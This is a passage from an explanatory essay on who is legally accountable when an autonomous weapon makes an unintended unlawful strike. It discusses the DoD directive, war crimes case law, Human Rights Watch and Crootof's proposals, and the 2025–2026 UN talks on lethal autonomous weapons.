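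This is weaker evidence than Schmitt and Thurnher suggested. The sentence sets a standard of conduct without a penalty, and the department can change its own policy. Other parts of the directive support their argument better. As Schmitt and Thurnher report, senior officials must approve most lethal autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions from a human. This limits the delay that makes a launch hard to justify. Commanders and operators must also be trained in what the system can and cannot do, so after a bad strike they would find it harder to claim they didn't know.

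In January 2023 the Department of Defense replaced this policy with a new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The new version keeps the sentence about appropriate care almost unchanged, with "will" in place of "must", and a department announcement confirmed that the requirement remained. The department added that any use of artificial intelligence in these weapons must be consistent with its ethical principles for the technology.

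The new version also changes the rules on what the weapon must show its operators. It now gives the example of a display that makes clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's. Such a display could help a court establish who was supposed to do what. The 2012 text required "traceable" feedback on the system's status, and the 2023 text requires "transparent" feedback. Transparency helps an operator during an attack, but an investigator needs a trace afterwards. The change may matter little in practice, because traceability is one of the ethical principles that the weapons must now follow.

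Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the department had revised its policy without radically changing it, and called the revision an inadequate response to concerns about accountability and other issues. People still disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July 2026 that the department should update its definitions. That disagreement has little effect on the duty of care, which applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

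## Who answers for an unlawful strike that no one intended?

Whether anyone answers for such a strike depends mainly on what the people who launched the weapon knew. Take again the aircraft that an army sends to destroy tanks in a border district, and suppose that it bombs a convoy of lorries carrying families. The example is invented, and the facts behind it could differ:

- A known defect: the operator knew that the aircraft could not tell lorries from tanks, and that civilians were using the road.
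- Stale data: the operator relied on week-old surveillance that showed only military vehicles. Families have since begun to flee along the road.
- A known error rate: the army tested the aircraft thoroughly and used it sensibly, with fresh information. The tests had shown that it attacks the wrong vehicles in 1 per cent of strikes, so the army should have expected about two mistakes in 200 strikes. The convoy was one of them.

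### The operator who knew

Schmitt and Thurnher consider responsibility clear when the operator knew of the weapon's defect. The operator is guilty of the war crime of indiscriminate attack, and so are superiors who ordered the attack or culpably ignored it.

A conviction from the Yugoslav wars supports them. In May 1995 Milan Martić, a leader of the Croatian Serbs, ordered a cluster rocket attack on Zagreb. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found in 2007 that the rockets could not hit a specific target at that range, and convicted Martić of attacking civilians. The presence of military targets in the city made no difference. If a weapon cannot recognise tanks, an operator who sends it down a road full of families is in much the same position.

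The operator need not have wanted the families dead. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, the same tribunal held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence was not. The International Criminal Court's statute has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack, and it generally requires more than recklessness. The accused must have meant to cause a result or known that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events". Marta Bo examined this problem in a 2021 article on autonomous weapons and the crime of attacking civilians. The outcome of a case depends largely on whether that crime covers people who knowingly took a risk, so the same operator might be convicted in one court and acquitted in another.

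### The operator who relied on old information

Because the data was stale, the strike was probably unlawful, but it may not have been a crime. If another surveillance flight was possible and the operator did not ask for one, the attack broke the rule on precautions and the state is responsible for the breach.

A prosecutor would have to show more than carelessness to convict the operator of a war crime. An operator who realised the data were probably out of date and launched anyway may have been reckless. One who never thought about it was negligent. Thurnher's 2014 test of reasonableness would count against both operators, but negligence usually does not satisfy the mental element of a war crime.

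The operator's commander would probably escape criminal liability as well. If the operator was only negligent, the operator committed no crime that the commander should have prevented or punished.

Armed forces can still punish neglect of duty through military discipline. In October 2015 the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban-held building and attacked it, killing 42 people. US Central Command's investigation found in 2016 that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict but had not committed a war crime, because they did not know they were hitting a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none. People chose the target, so autonomy was not the reason no one was tried.

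### Is it reckless to accept a known error rate?

The error-rate case is the hardest of the three, partly because the strike may not have been unlawful. Schmitt and Thurnher ask whether the decision to launch was reasonable, and here it was. If that is the right test, the deaths were the tragic result of a lawful attack, and neither the operator nor the state has broken the law. Someone who thinks that bombing civilians by mistake is always a breach would say the state is responsible. Either way, a criminal court would need to find a guilty mind to convict anyone.

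The army did know that a mistake was possible. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I describes recklessness as the attitude of someone who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". Read literally, that definition covers any commander who launches the aircraft after seeing the test results. It also covers every artillery officer, and nobody thinks that accepting this risk is enough to make firing artillery a war crime.

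Criminal codes often also require that the risk be unjustified. The Model Penal Code, which has influenced the law of many US states, requires the accused to have consciously disregarded a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk. Under this definition, whether accepting a 1 per cent risk is reckless depends on the justification for it. If human pilots would have bombed four civilian convoys in the same 200 strikes, sending the aircraft instead was hardly reckless. If they would have bombed none, the army accepted two wrong strikes for some other reason, perhaps to protect its crews, and would have to justify that choice.

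The average can also obscure a risk that the commander could have avoided. Suppose 20 of the 200 strikes take place at dusk and both expected mistakes fall among them. The error rate is then 10 per cent at dusk and close to zero at other times. It is much easier to call a commander reckless for launching at dusk if they knew this and could have waited until morning with little disadvantage.

A general who approves a whole campaign is more likely to be responsible for a wrong strike than the operator of a single flight. If each strike has a 1 per cent chance of error and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike in 200 is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, and over 1,000 strikes it is almost certain. A prosecutor might therefore argue that the general knew civilians would die in the ordinary course of events. But the same argument would apply to a general who orders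 1,000 ordinary air raids, knowing that some will go wrong. Unless courts are willing to convict that general too, they would probably require knowledge of the danger in a particular attack.

Strike results during the campaign may matter more than the original tests. If the aircraft makes six mistakes in its first 100 strikes, its true error rate is very unlikely to be 1 per cent, because the chance of six or more mistakes at that rate is about one in 2,000. A commander who sees those results and continues without an inquiry is no longer relying on sound tests, and is approaching the position of the operator who knew about the defect.

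### Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap*

Human Rights Watch, again working with Harvard's human rights clinic, examined the possible defendants in more detail in *Mind the Gap* (2015) than it had in 2012. It began with the weapon, which cannot form criminal intent, falls outside the jurisdiction of international courts and cannot be punished. It expected people to be directly responsible only if they specifically intended to use the weapon to break the law.

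It then considered command responsibility, on the grounds that a fully autonomous weapon resembles a human soldier in some ways. It found problems with each part of the doctrine:

- The subordinate must have committed a crime, or be about to commit one, and a machine without a mental state cannot do so.
- The commander must have known or had reason to know of the crime. A commander may not understand the technology well enough to foresee a specific unlawful act by a machine built to act independently.
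- The commander must have failed to prevent or punish the crime. Besides repeating its 2012 doubts about reprogramming and punishing a machine, Human Rights Watch noted that communications may have broken down or the weapon may act too fast.

These objections do not address Schmitt and Thurnher's argument, in which the subordinate is the human operator. Human Rights Watch also set the standard for direct responsibility too high. The operator who knew of the defect could be convicted for recklessness, at least in a court that followed the Galić judgment. In 2012 the organisation had accepted that a reckless commander would probably be liable. Its argument is much stronger in the cases of the stale data and the error rate, where there may be no reckless person to convict.

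Human Rights Watch also doubted that victims could sue. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and these would require technical experts. The group used the United States as its main example because American law is relatively friendly to litigation and the country leads in autonomous technology. Even there, the government is immune from claims over wartime combat, harm suffered in a foreign country, and policy decisions, which probably include the choice of weapons. Contractors are also protected from claims over wartime combat, and they are generally immune if they built the weapon to government specifications and did not mislead the government about known dangers.

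A family from the border district would face nearly all of these barriers. Even if a court heard the case, the family would have to prove that the aircraft was defective. That would be difficult in the error-rate case, because the aircraft performed as the tests had predicted.

Human Rights Watch considered a scheme that would pay victims without requiring proof of fault. It doubted that governments would adopt one and argued that compensation alone would not provide meaningful accountability, because nobody would be found at fault. In a 2025 report, *A Hazard to Human Rights*, it added that autonomous weapons would undermine the right to a remedy under human rights law.

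### Is it enough for the state to pay?

The law professor Rebecca Crootof accepted much of this diagnosis but drew a different conclusion. In *War Torts* (2016), she treated deliberate misuse as the easy case and focused on acts that look like war crimes although nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, such as an autonomous weapon sinking a cruise ship or shooting down a passenger jet. She found that existing international law makes no one criminally liable in such cases.

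Crootof thought a successful ban was unlikely and might do harm. She proposed that states answer for "war torts", which she defined as serious violations of international humanitarian law that give rise to state responsibility. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. She compared the situation to the Industrial Revolution, when dangerous machines led courts to develop modern tort law. War torts would exist alongside war crimes, so a state's payment would not protect a guilty operator from prosecution.

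Thurnher had also relied on the state in 2012, but only to defend the legality of the weapons, and he did not explain how a victim's family would get compensation. Crootof wanted to change what happens to victims and thought this required a new legal regime.

Under the present system, victims of an unlawful strike might wait a long time for compensation. Foreign courts generally cannot hear claims against a state for what its forces did in war. The International Court of Justice confirmed this in 2012, when it ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing such claims over the Second World War. Victims therefore depend on their own government to bring a claim and pass on the money. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda in that court in 1999 over Uganda's conduct in the Congo wars. The court found Uganda responsible in 2005 but did not set the compensation until 2022,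 when it awarded $325 million of the more than $11 billion Congo had requested.

Making the state pay has one clear advantage in the error-rate case, because the state decides how much testing to fund and how many strikes to order, and so can do more than the operator to reduce mistakes. But its incentive to do so depends on how much it must pay. After the Kunduz attack, the United States gave about $6,000 for each person killed, as condolence rather than compensation it owed. At that rate, 20 deaths in each of two convoys would cost $240,000, far less than a single cruise missile.

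Crootof's definition of a war tort also leaves a problem, because it requires a violation. If a reasonable launch with a 1 per cent error rate breaks no rule, the state owes nothing for the convoy. A scheme that covered these families would have to make the state liable however careful it had been. States have accepted such liability in at least one other field. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state pays for damage its space objects cause on the ground, whether or not it was at fault.

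### Human mistakes also go unpunished

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller questions whether autonomy makes much difference to accountability. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that critics compare the machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and reasons well under fire. Real soldiers make many mistakes, and honest ones also go unpunished because they are not war crimes.

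A US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the people watching an aid worker's car took him for a bomber. The US Air Force's inspector general found no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody. If the lack of a guilty person were enough to rule out a weapon, that drone would have been ruled out too, even though people controlled it throughout.

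This is a strong reply to the claim that autonomous weapons create a wholly new kind of gap. It is less convincing as a defence of the gap, since the families in Kabul also had a reasonable complaint. Autonomy could also make such cases more common. After a human mistake, investigators can ask the person who chose the target what they saw, and can discipline them for carelessness. After the convoy strike, there may be only a commander who read a test report and engineers who wrote the software years earlier. A software fault may also be present in every aircraft in the fleet, while one pilot's bad judgement affects only that pilot's missions. Heller's comparison therefore depends partly on whether the machines make fewer mistakes than people, which would have to be measured for each weapon and each kind of fighting.

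### What states have agreed in the UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Russia and the United States argued that existing law was sufficient, ThePrint reported in March 2026, while others wanted new rules to close what they saw as accountability gaps.

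The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from December 2025, said that states and individuals remain responsible "for their decisions with regard to LAWS", because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. It would require states to ensure individual accountability, keep the weapons under a responsible chain of human command, and have effective ways to investigate incidents that might involve violations.

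This is close to a narrow reading of what Schmitt and Thurnher wrote in 2013, that people answer for their decisions about the weapon. In the error-rate case the decision may have been sound, so the accountability part would add little. That part also did not mention compensation. Stop Killer Robots, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), welcomed the wording on machines but insisted that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control.

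Other parts of the draft might better protect the convoy. GGE on LAWS proposed limits on how long a weapon operates, where, and how many attacks it makes. A short time limit would reduce the danger from stale data, and a cap of 50 attacks would cut the expected number of mistakes at a 1 per cent error rate from two to one half. The draft also prohibited the use of weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. In a working paper for the August session, the International Committee of the Red Cross linked this prohibition to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks (ICRC 2026). It is unclear how the prohibition would apply to a weapon with a known error rate, since the army can predict roughly how many mistakes it will make but not where.

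Human Rights Watch now works within this framework. In September 2026 its representative urged states to adopt the draft or a stronger one (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). The organisation wanted to keep the draft's accountability measures and its requirements that the weapons be traceable and explainable, which would help investigators after a bad strike. It also wanted the prohibitions to cover weapons that target people. These demands are narrower than its 2012 call to ban all fully autonomous weapons, since the draft would regulate some of them rather than ban them.

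The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the agreed elements included measures on responsibility and accountability. Austria complained at the meeting that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs were gone. The deleted paragraphs included an instruction for states not to manufacture or acquire weapons they could not use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September 2026, the chair removed it because some delegations thought its "shall" sounded like a treaty.

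The final report describes the weapons as able to identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. The chair explained, in the United Nations transcript of 4 September, that it matters whether people picked the targets. An operator who sends the aircraft against one particular column of tanks has chosen a specific group of targets. If the operator instead tells it to find tanks in the district, the system chooses among them and falls within the description.

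In a network of sensors and weapons, one part may detect a target, another may confirm it and a third may attack, and these roles can change with the circumstances, as Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). An operator might then launch a weapon without knowing which sensor will identify its target, which would make it harder to judge whether the launch was reasonable.

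The agreed elements are not law. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that they create no new obligations and that "must" in the text only reflects duties each state already has. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said the report did not fully reflect the progress of the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

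Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting those negotiations at the review conference in November but failed to get consensus. On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for blocking stronger language.
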